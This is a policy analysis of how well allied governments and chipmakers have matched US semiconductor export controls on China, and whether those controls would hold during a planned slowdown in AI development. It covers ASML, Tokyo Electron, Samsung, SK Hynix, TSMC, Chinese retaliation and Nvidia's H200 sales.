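Delays like these would weaken a slowdown. Suppose the US stops training new frontier models for a year and discovers in the first month that Chinese factories can use a Japanese machine not covered by export controls. If Japan takes as long to restrict it as it did in 2023, the factories could keep buying it until about the tenth month. The two senior members of the House committee warned the Dutch and Japanese governments in October 2024 that controls would lose their effect if each update took "a year or more".

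### The remaining gaps

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, sort American controls into four kinds, which restrict particular goods, buyers or uses, or restrict services. Of these, the Netherlands and Japan have done the most with controls on particular goods.

The Netherlands and Japan restrict some sales by customer, but less strictly than the US, which requires a licence for nearly any American machine going to the advanced Chinese factories it has listed. Neither ally does this for all its machines, so a listed factory can buy many Dutch or Japanese machines without an American licence, including etching and deposition tools that work for both old and new chips. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to listed companies fell in early 2025, according to data from the House Select Committee on the CCP, but those sales may only have been postponed.

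Servicing is a bigger gap for any plan that lasts more than a year. The US requires a licence to support advanced Chinese factories, including by repairing machines already installed there. The committee found no comparable allied rule in October 2025. ASML lists a centre in China as one of its main repair centres. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two factories in Huawei's network. The US had approved none of these applications when investigators looked, but most of ASML's exports don't need American approval. ASML was still servicing machines in China in late 2026, which the MATCH Act would ban.

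Parts are another weakness in the controls. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. Chinese toolmakers can no longer legally buy American components, according to Allen, but Japanese and European companies also make them. American Compass wants the US to apply the foreign direct product rule to Japanese suppliers of critical DUV parts when the final buyer is in China, which suggests it considers Japan's own rules too loose. In a slowdown of two or three years, these parts could matter more than finished machines, because they would help China make its own machines, which no foreign government could withhold.

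China can also still buy older lithography machines. Dry DUV machines can't print the finest layers of an AI processor, but they can print many of the others. China bought 64% of the dry DUV machines ASML sold in 2024. The Dutch government can refuse exports of immersion machines, and the control's effect depends on how often it does.

Allen and Goldston found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but can generally control exports of some advanced machines that aren't on the international control lists. They don't think missing legal powers fully explain the gaps in allied controls. Allies' willingness to act and capacity to enforce the rules also matter, and the US would find these harder to change through legal assistance.

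### How durable the controls have been

The Netherlands and Japan have a very good record of keeping controls once they impose them. For seven years, the Netherlands has refused to license EUV machines. Dutch trade ministers from three parties have introduced, extended or kept the DUV rules, and Japan has added to its controls under three prime ministers. The current Dutch minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, says the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" by the MATCH Act, but he is resisting new restrictions and hasn't offered to drop the existing ones.

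But a government could keep a control in place and still weaken it by approving more licences. CSIS pointed out in 2023 that the Dutch government might never publish a change in how it judges applications. Outsiders could see whether the policy had changed if the government published how many immersion machines it approved for China each year, by model and type of factory. A rise in approvals for factories that supply Huawei, or even a single EUV licence, would count seriously against the Dutch record.

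The Netherlands and Japan have matched US rules too slowly for a one-year slowdown, but perhaps fast enough for a three-year one. The next major US rule will test whether they have become faster. If they match it within two months, before Chinese factories can place and receive many orders, the delays of 2022 to 2024 will look like a result of having to build a new system. If they take ten months again, American planners should assume that every future rule will face a similar delay.

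Coverage is the weakest of the three. The controls are strict on the machines China most obviously lacks and much looser on those it uses now, and the Dutch and Japanese governments mostly designed them that way. Both said they wanted to limit disruption to their companies, and both treated military use as the danger. A plan that needs China to stay a year or more behind in AI would require both governments to go further, starting with coaters and repairs. If Japan stopped Tokyo Electron's sales of DUV coaters to SMIC by refusing the licences, that would be better evidence of willingness than another addition to the list of EUV equipment.

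## How far South Korea and Taiwan have restricted memory and chip manufacture

South Korea and Taiwan have adopted fewer export controls of their own than the Netherlands and Japan, and did so later, but their companies have mostly followed American rules. Neither country is exempt from the December 2024 rule on chipmaking machines, and Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all make chips with American tools. The US can therefore regulate many of these companies' sales directly, whatever their governments decide.

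Both governments also rely on the US for defence. The US keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, and Taiwan buys most of its imported weapons from American companies. But Japan also depends on American protection, and it still wrote its own controls. A bigger difference is that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own factories in China, while ASML and Tokyo Electron sell machines to Chinese factories. Washington can withhold the American tools that the Korean and Taiwanese companies' factories need, and Beijing can withhold Chinese workers, electricity and permits.

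### The Korean plants in China

Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND, memory that keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) estimates how much of each company's output comes from China and gives the companies' own investment figures.

| Plant | Product | China's share of the company's output, 2025 | Investment in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
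|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 30–35% | 465 billion won | +67.5% |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 35–40% | 581 billion won | +102% |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 40–45% | 441 billion won | +52% |

The three investments total about $1 billion. Neither company could replace this output quickly, so both have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Chinese government.

Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China do little for Chinese AI directly, because both companies make their HBM in South Korea. SK Hynix's Wuxi plant is the most relevant to AI because it makes DRAM, and HBM consists of stacked DRAM. SK Hynix has upgraded the plant to the 1a process, the same generation that Samsung has used for HBM3E. It also wanted to install EUV machines there, but American officials objected in 2021.

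### From a waiver to annual licences

The American controls of October 2022 applied to advanced chip factories in China regardless of who owned them. The US Commerce Department gave the Korean companies a year's permission to keep importing tools, then in 2023 made that permission open-ended by naming their plants validated end-users. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export authorizations expanded for Chinese facilities of Korean companies*, officials approve a particular plant and a list of goods, which suppliers can then ship without a licence for each order.

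The Commerce Department announced on 29 August 2025 that these waivers would end on 31 December. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it expected 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. The bureau said in a statement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), that it would let the companies run their existing plants but not expand or upgrade them.

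The US replaced the waivers with annual licences that limit quantities. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reports that the US had granted them to both companies by the end of December. Over a three-year slowdown, the licences would come up for renewal about three times. Each renewal would give the US a chance to demand something from each company, but it could also lead the companies to conclude that American supply was unreliable.

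Samsung and SK Hynix both seem to have prepared for the end of the waiver. TrendForce cites a Korean newspaper report that SK Hynix's investment in equipment for its Chinese plants grew tenfold in 2025, the waiver's last year, partly because it moved machines there from South Korea. TrendForce's *Samsung Xi’an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026) reports that Samsung has continued upgrading its Xi'an plant, moving from 128 layers of memory cells to 236, and aims to reach 286 by the end of 2026. Samsung may have obtained the machines before the waiver ended, or American officials may have been less strict about upgrades than their statement suggested. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026) reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027.

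The US has been stricter about expansion. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York state if the US let it ship more American tools to Dalian, China. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that company executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times after late August, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, wouldn't allow more tools for upgrades or expansion. On 4 December 2026, two people told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the plan, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One of them also blamed a weaker NAND market, so the US refusal probably wasn't the only reason.

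Kessler held firm with $45 billion at stake, which is impressive, but this does little for a slowdown because NAND isn't the memory that Chinese AI chips lack. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the US is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Lee notes that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

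The dispute could also help Chinese toolmakers. The Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix are testing Chinese machines, which cost 20–30% less than Western ones, in case the US tightens its rules on exports and repairs. The tests may not lead to orders, but a demanding foreign customer can help a supplier improve. Allen describes how Tesla's Shanghai factory did this for Chinese parts makers, which now also supply Tesla's competitors. If Samsung did the same for Chinese toolmakers, SMIC and CXMT could buy the improved machines, and the Dutch and Japanese controls would matter less.

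### HBM before and after the ban

China was an important market for Samsung's HBM until the US banned the sales. The Manila Times (2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and Chinese start-ups were stockpiling HBM because they expected a ban, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. In December, analysts cited by DIGITIMES put the share at 20%. SK Hynix depended less on Chinese sales because it sold mainly to American companies.

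The US rule of 2 December 2024 restricts memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. According to The Asia Business Daily, the rule covered every kind of HBM then in production. The rule also applied to HBM made in South Korea, through the foreign direct product rule.

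By then Huawei had its stockpile of 13 million stacks. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) cites an estimate that this was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips, at eight stacks each. The South Korean government could have required licences during the nearly four months between the reports of stockpiling and the American rule, and it knew what the US wanted. On 10 September 2024 Alan Estevez, then in charge of American export controls, said that Korean companies should supply HBM to the US and its allies instead of China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. The US was also slow, since it could have issued its own rule that summer. The delay still matters in 2026 because Huawei is still making chips with that memory.

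When the US limited exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, the South Korean government said it could minimise the impact by switching to export methods that the US still allowed. One gap was that the limit didn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some Samsung memory was reaching China attached to simple processors that a buyer could remove. A government that shared the purpose of the ban would have looked for such routes and closed them.

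Samsung told investors in January 2025 to expect "a temporary constraint on HBM sales", partly because of the American rule, according to Fortune's *Samsung's chip division underwhelms in costly AI memory race* (2025). Samsung doesn't publish HBM sales by country, so outsiders can't measure how much its sales to China fell. But Huawei's efforts to get HBM from CXMT suggest that the legal supply has largely stopped. Samsung can also afford to comply, since it may now lead the world in HBM revenue without selling openly to Huawei.

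That could change during a slowdown. If American companies trained fewer large models and ordered less HBM, Samsung and SK Hynix would have unsold memory while Chinese buyers were short of it.

South Korea's commercial interest in the ban is mixed. Unlike ASML, its memory makers compete directly with Chinese firms, and its industry minister called China's progress in AI memory "truly chilling", according to MLex. This competition gives South Korea a good reason to keep chipmaking machines away from CXMT. But refusing to sell HBM to Huawei gives CXMT a large customer that has no other supplier. A Korean official who worried only about Chinese competition might reasonably prefer to keep selling to Huawei.

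### South Korea's own controls

In September 2024 the US restricted exports of quantum computers, advanced chipmaking machines and some related goods, but exempted countries that had adopted similar controls. South Korea wasn't among them, according to Daum's *U.S. Commerce Dept. issues new export controls for quantum computing, chip making*. The Asia Business Daily reports that on 6 December South Korea's trade ministry proposed adding 21 items to its own control list, including quantum computers and 3D printers. Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* dates the final decree to 28 February 2025, 175 days after the American rule.

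In July 2026 the ministry proposed a much bigger expansion of its chip restrictions, due to take effect on 1 September. According to *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a summary by the law firm BKL, the proposal removes the connection speed condition from the rule for AI processors. The existing rule applied only to chips with both a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and connections of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800.

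Nvidia had used the same gap in the first American rule to sell China chips with slower connections, and the US closed the gap in October 2023. Even the new Korean threshold is looser than the main American one of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 scores about 5,000, so it exceeds the American threshold but not the Korean one.

The proposal also adds lithography machines and several kinds of deposition tool. Some closely match tools that the US restricted in 2022 and Japan in 2023. South Korea makes far fewer such machines than Japan, so the delay probably did less harm. BKL's list of changes includes neither HBM nor the bonding machines that stack it, although South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading maker of those machines.

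South Korea can restrict exports broadly when it chooses. According to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026), its controls on Russia grew from 57 items in 2022 to 1,402. For goods that aren't on the ordinary control list but could help a weapons programme, the government's classification form lists Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus as destinations, but not China.

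Trade explains much of this. Chips made up more than $60 billion of South Korea's $121 billion of exports in September 2026 (주, 2026, *반도체 수출, 단일품목 첫 600억 달러…9월 수출 1200억 달러 역대 최대*). A chip dispute with China would threaten half the country's exports, as well as the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian.

South Korean authorities are much tougher when technology leaks to Chinese competitors. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT. Such cases help the US keep China behind, but the South Korean government would pursue them even if the US didn't ask.

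### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

TSMC lost a large customer when it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Allen still counts it, along with Apple and Nvidia, among the main beneficiaries of the early controls, because the controls held back China's efforts to do without foreign technology.

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC had already told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese designer that had ordered the matching chips. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Outside estimates put the number of processors Huawei got this way at two to three million. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so they would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs, nearly as many as the memory stockpile could supply.

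A foundry can see the size and layout of a chip it makes, but it doesn't normally see where the customer sends the finished product. Sophgo wasn't on the American Entity List when it placed its orders, so checking its name against the list wouldn't have flagged it. But TSMC had good reason to ask more questions than it did, because the processors were unusually large and a Chinese company was ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them.

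The US responded first, ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring foundries to treat any chip made at 16 nanometres or finer as a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted designer or packaging company could show otherwise. Packaging companies can catch a customer who lied to the foundry, because they can count a chip's transistors and check whether it has HBM. Companies had to comply by 31 January (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, Federal Register, 2025).

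In November 2026 the US sharply narrowed the fast track for chips that go through approved packaging companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the US wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and that the change may hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms.

### Taiwan's own controls

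On 10 June 2025 Taiwan's government added 601 organisations from several countries to its list of restricted buyers, including Huawei, SMIC and many of their subsidiaries. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send them controlled goods. The US had listed Huawei six years earlier and SMIC four and a half years earlier.

The delay made little difference to TSMC, because American law already applied to it, but it mattered more for companies that the US government watched less closely. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip factories linked to Huawei. Taiwan's economy minister replied that they were providing wastewater treatment and similar services, not important technology. Chip factories need those services, and the 2025 listing may not stop all such work because it covers controlled goods.

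Taiwan is stricter about its chipmaking secrets. Since 2022, anyone who takes the most important technologies to China has faced up to 12 years in prison. The government's list of these technologies includes chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and finer. In March 2025 investigators accused SMIC of using a Samoan company as a front to recruit engineers in Taiwan. That August, prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process, in the first indictments involving TSMC under the 2022 provisions. They said a former TSMC engineer had wanted the information for his new employer, Tokyo Electron.

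The secrets in that case were going to Japan, so Taiwan's government was protecting TSMC rather than enforcing a joint policy against China. The same law still helps keep TSMC's methods from SMIC, but it came too late to stop some important departures. Liang Mong-song, a former head of research at TSMC, has been co-chief executive of SMIC since 2017 and led its work on 7-nanometre chips.

Taiwan also limits what TSMC can make in China. TSMC's factory in Nanjing uses 16- and 28-nanometre processes and has about 3% of the company's capacity. It lost its American waiver on the same date as the Korean plants, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) reports that it, too, got an annual licence. TSMC could lose the plant without much damage, but SK Hynix could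 not lose its Wuxi plant as easily. The Chinese government therefore has much more leverage over South Korea's largest chipmakers than over Taiwan's.

### Blockade or war

If Taiwan defected by letting TSMC make Huawei's chips again, China would gain a supplier, but TSMC could still supply the US. The US could threaten TSMC or offer Taiwan something in return for stopping. A Chinese blockade, by contrast, would cut off American companies as well, and Taiwan's government couldn't end it by changing its policy.

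TSMC makes its most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, according to American Compass. Losing imports could stop those factories even if they weren't attacked. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, gets almost half its electricity from natural gas, and keeps only about 11 days of gas in reserve. The government could ration electricity and give TSMC priority, but the factories also need imported chemicals and spare parts.

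On the estimates given earlier, Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If a blockade cut Nvidia's production to a tenth, Nvidia would produce only 2.6 times as much as Huawei. American companies would still have the chips they had already installed, and China would lose its supply of new smuggled chips, most of which also come from Taiwan. But SMIC could keep making chips on the mainland, so China's share of the world's computing power would probably grow.

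China wouldn't gain a working TSMC by invading. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. Even if they didn't, the machines wouldn't run for long without ASML's parts and engineers. An invasion would hurt the US lead mainly by stopping the supply of American chips.

A planned slowdown would be unlikely to survive a war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about a tenth of world output, and a blockade about half as much. A US president facing either would be under great pressure to use every advantage in AI, including models that safety researchers hadn't finished testing. A slowdown might make war a little less likely if Chinese leaders feared the US was about to build a decisive weapon, but only if they believed the slowdown was real.

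### Arizona and Taiwan's reasons to cooperate

Making more chips in the US would reduce this risk. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and it has said about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and finer will eventually be there. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has asked for more. In January 2026 he spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the US as part of a deal that also lowered tariffs. Taiwan's vice-premier said moving 40% would be impossible.

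Taiwan's government limits which chipmaking technology TSMC can move abroad. In late 2025 officials described a rule that TSMC's foreign factories must stay two generations behind its most advanced process in Taiwan. Under that rule, TSMC's Arizona factories could make many AI chips but not the newest ones. Packaging is another constraint. TSMC was still doing the advanced packaging in Taiwan when it and Nvidia unveiled the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona in October 2025.

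Some people in Taiwan worry that the US would have less reason to defend the island once the US could make its own chips. If they are right, Taiwan would lose bargaining power and some of the protection its chip industry provides, known as the "silicon shield". Taiwan would still have reasons not to supply Huawei. Its government keeps chips from China mainly because it fears China, and it would need American weapons more if its chips protected it less. A bigger TSMC presence in Arizona would also expose more of the company to fines and seizures by American prosecutors.

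The risk is political and would develop more slowly. If Taiwanese voters came to think that the US had taken the factories and might not defend them, more of them might want an accommodation with Beijing. The next presidential election is due in January 2028, and the main opposition party, the Kuomintang, favours closer ties with China. A three-year slowdown that began in 2027 might have to survive a change of government in Taipei. But most of TSMC's best factories will still be in Taiwan for at least that long, so the US will need the island about as much as it does now.

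### Obedient companies, slower governments

Neither government seems to have withdrawn a chip control on China after adopting it. That record is less impressive than the Dutch or Japanese one, because most of the controls are recent and much of the restriction comes from American law. The table compares some of these controls with the US rules they most resemble.

| US restriction | Nearest Korean or Taiwanese equivalent | Delay |
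|---|---|---|
| Huawei, May 2019 | Taiwan's listing, June 2025 | Six years |
| SMIC, December 2020 | Taiwan's listing, June 2025 | Four and a half years |
| Deposition tools, October 2022 | South Korea's proposal, due September 2026 | Nearly four years |
| Quantum computers and related goods, September 2024 | South Korea's decree, February 2025 | 175 days |
| HBM, December 2024 | Not among the changes BKL lists for 2026 | — |

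Most of these delays are far longer than the Dutch and Japanese ones, but the companies didn't wait for their governments. TSMC dropped Huawei four months after the rule changed, and the HBM ban took effect within a month. For a one-year slowdown, this record is better than the equipment states', provided the US writes the rule before Chinese buyers can stock up.

The restrictions work well against sales that a large company knows are illegal, but poorly against sales through intermediaries. Companies with strong reason to fear American penalties failed to stop both Sophgo's orders and the sale of memory attached to simple processors. Local licensing officers and police are best placed to investigate such buyers, but South Korea and Taiwan have used them mostly to protect their companies' secrets.

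South Korea could improve its record by putting HBM on its own control list and prosecuting someone for diverting it to China. Taiwan could do so by prosecuting an intermediary that orders chips for Huawei. A new Huawei processor containing TSMC silicon or Korean HBM made after January 2025 would count against them, and a laboratory could establish the parts' origin and date from their markings. A skilled smuggler might account for one such processor, but hundreds of thousands would mean that American law can't control Taiwanese chips and Korean memory without much more help from the two governments.

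## What Chinese retaliation and American reversals do to cooperation

When a supplier state restricts sales to China, its companies lose orders and the Chinese government may punish the whole country. The supplier states have kept their chip controls anyway, even while the US was putting tariffs on their exports and letting Nvidia sell China better chips. A slowdown would test them in a new way, because they would be turning away Chinese customers to protect a lead that American developers had stopped extending.

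### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China can retaliate most easily by withholding metals. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and 60% of its germanium, which are used in radar, fibre optics, night-vision lenses and some specialised chips. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first DUV rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for both metals from 1 August. Chinese exports of both fell to zero in August. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September, as planned.

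The cost was small because buyers had stocked up in July and exports resumed in the autumn. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would cut American output by $3.4 billion, or about a hundredth of one percent. China imposed such a ban on the US that December, the day after the US restricted HBM. The US kept its restrictions, and China suspended the ban in November 2025. According to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, but American military users still can't buy the metals.

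Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, have given China far more leverage. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them and for the magnets that contain them. The rule applied to every country, so an American decision hurt Japan and Europe. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car for more than a week, and several European car-parts suppliers shut production lines.

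In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, adding five metals and claiming authority over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would decide case by case on sales for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or for making the machines that produce those chips. The controls were in effect China's own foreign direct product rule, which it could have used against ASML and TSMC.

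Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. For a year, China suspended the October controls and the US suspended a new rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation loosening an export control, and the US was the country that loosened it.

China has since extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Congress hopes to pass the defence bill with the MATCH Act in it shortly before the new date. If China kept renewing the truce two months at a time, it would have six chances to threaten the supplier states during a one-year slowdown.

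### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple transistors and diodes. A modern car contains hundreds of them. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US restrictions on Wingtech. On 30 September, the day after the US published its rule on subsidiaries, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. The government said it feared that the company's technology and production were moving to China. A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive.

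On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to the head of the Chinese unit, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Honda halted a factory in Mexico, and German carmakers warned they might have to stop production too.

The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and called this a gesture of goodwill. By then shipments were already restarting under the truce between Trump and Xi (Chaiyaporn 2025, *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce*). The Netherlands had taken a risk partly because of an American rule, and Washington then suspended that rule and settled part of the dispute with Beijing.

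Within two months, the Dutch government dropped the measure that had provoked China, though it didn't relax any control on chipmaking machines. It may be more willing to hold out over ASML, because China can't stop European car factories by refusing to buy lithography machines, although it could stop them by withholding rare earths.

The dispute has also done lasting damage to Nexperia, which is still split more than a year later, although its interim chief executive thinks the two halves could reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). The Dutch half wants $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). The Chinese half says it began mass production on larger wafers less than 11 months after losing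 its Dutch supply, according to a state newspaper (Zhang, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). Nexperia's parts are far simpler than AI processors, so that speed is little guide to how fast SMIC could replace Dutch machines.

ASML has repair staff in China but no big factory that the Chinese government could seize or close. Samsung and SK Hynix do have big factories there, and a Nexperia-style dispute over one of them would be much more expensive.

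### Japan after the remark on Taiwan

On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition under which Japan may use force to help an ally. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military purposes. It also opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films.

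Chinese visits to Japan in December were 45% lower than a year earlier. An economist at the Nomura Research Institute estimated that a lasting travel boycott would cost Japan ¥2.2 trillion a year, just under 0.4% of its economy. Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark and won a large majority in February 2026. Japan's rule closing the FPGA loophole took effect that month. Officials had probably prepared the rule before the dispute, but they didn't shelve it.

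China was punishing Japan for a statement about Taiwan, so this is indirect evidence about chip controls. A threat from 2024 is more direct evidence. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. Japan extended its controls on goods in 2025 anyway, but that October it still had no rule against servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. The threat may have deterred such a rule, or Japanese officials may not have wanted one.

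South Korea's experience was similar. After it agreed to host an American missile-defence battery, China restricted group tours and closed many of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. Visits from China fell by almost half in 2017. South Korea kept the battery but told China in October of that year that it wasn't considering additional ones.

Retaliation therefore seems better at discouraging new measures than at reversing old ones. A government that has refused EUV licences for seven years has already absorbed most of the harm from doing so. This is a problem for Plan B, because each new refusal it needed, such as an end to repairs, would give China a new reason to retaliate.

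Supplier states can prepare for Chinese retaliation, but slowly. Japan got about 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010, when a dispute over a fishing boat interrupted supplies. It invested in an Australian mining company, and more than a decade later it had cut China's share to around 60%. A slowdown of one to three years would be too short for that, so stockpiles would matter more than new mines.

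### Selling the H200

American policy on Nvidia's sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which computes more than six times as fast as the H20. The US would take 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026.

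Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports" of the chips so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that licensed sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, after the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping and didn't explain why.

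The same story says that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports. But the $2.4 billion in revenue would cover fewer than 100,000 chips, even at $25,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, the stored chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and China could have them soon after Beijing approved the imports.

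Congress has been moving the other way, as Chow noted in July. Support for tighter rules grew in November, when a scandal broke over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a partner company that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" for limits (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Lawmakers also criticised the administration for refusing to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

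The AI Overwatch Act is one of the bills due to go into the defence bill. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress dropped a similar measure in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, so allies have reason to wait for the vote before relying on this one.

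### The allied complaint and the American reply

Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, complained to parliament in November that Washington wants stricter rules from its allies but still lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites the Dutch news agency ANP. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (Xinhua, 2026). The Dutch parliament has warned American lawmakers in a letter that they risk undermining the technological advantage they want to protect (*Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, The Hague Insider, 2026).

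Revenue figures support Sjoerdsma's point. NVIDIA's $2.4 billion of licensed sales made up about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue that quarter, while China provides about 20% of ASML's revenue. The US is asking ASML to risk a much larger share of its revenue than NVIDIA earned from the sales that Washington approved.

Taiwan and South Korea have less reason to complain, because TSMC manufactures the H200 and South Korean companies make much of its memory. When the US licenses H200 sales to China, these companies earn money too. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers gain much less, because they sell the same machines to TSMC whether or not its chips go to China.

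Washington replies that selling China older American chips keeps it dependent. In July 2025, when the US was about to allow H20 sales to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes a related argument that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the US should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them.

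The evidence so far is against the dependence argument. Chinese companies want the H200, but their government has limited imports to avoid depending on it. The argument would also justify selling China DUV machines and repairing them, since those keep Chinese factories dependent on ASML. A US official can't easily use it to defend Nvidia's sales while rejecting it when the Dutch defend ASML's.

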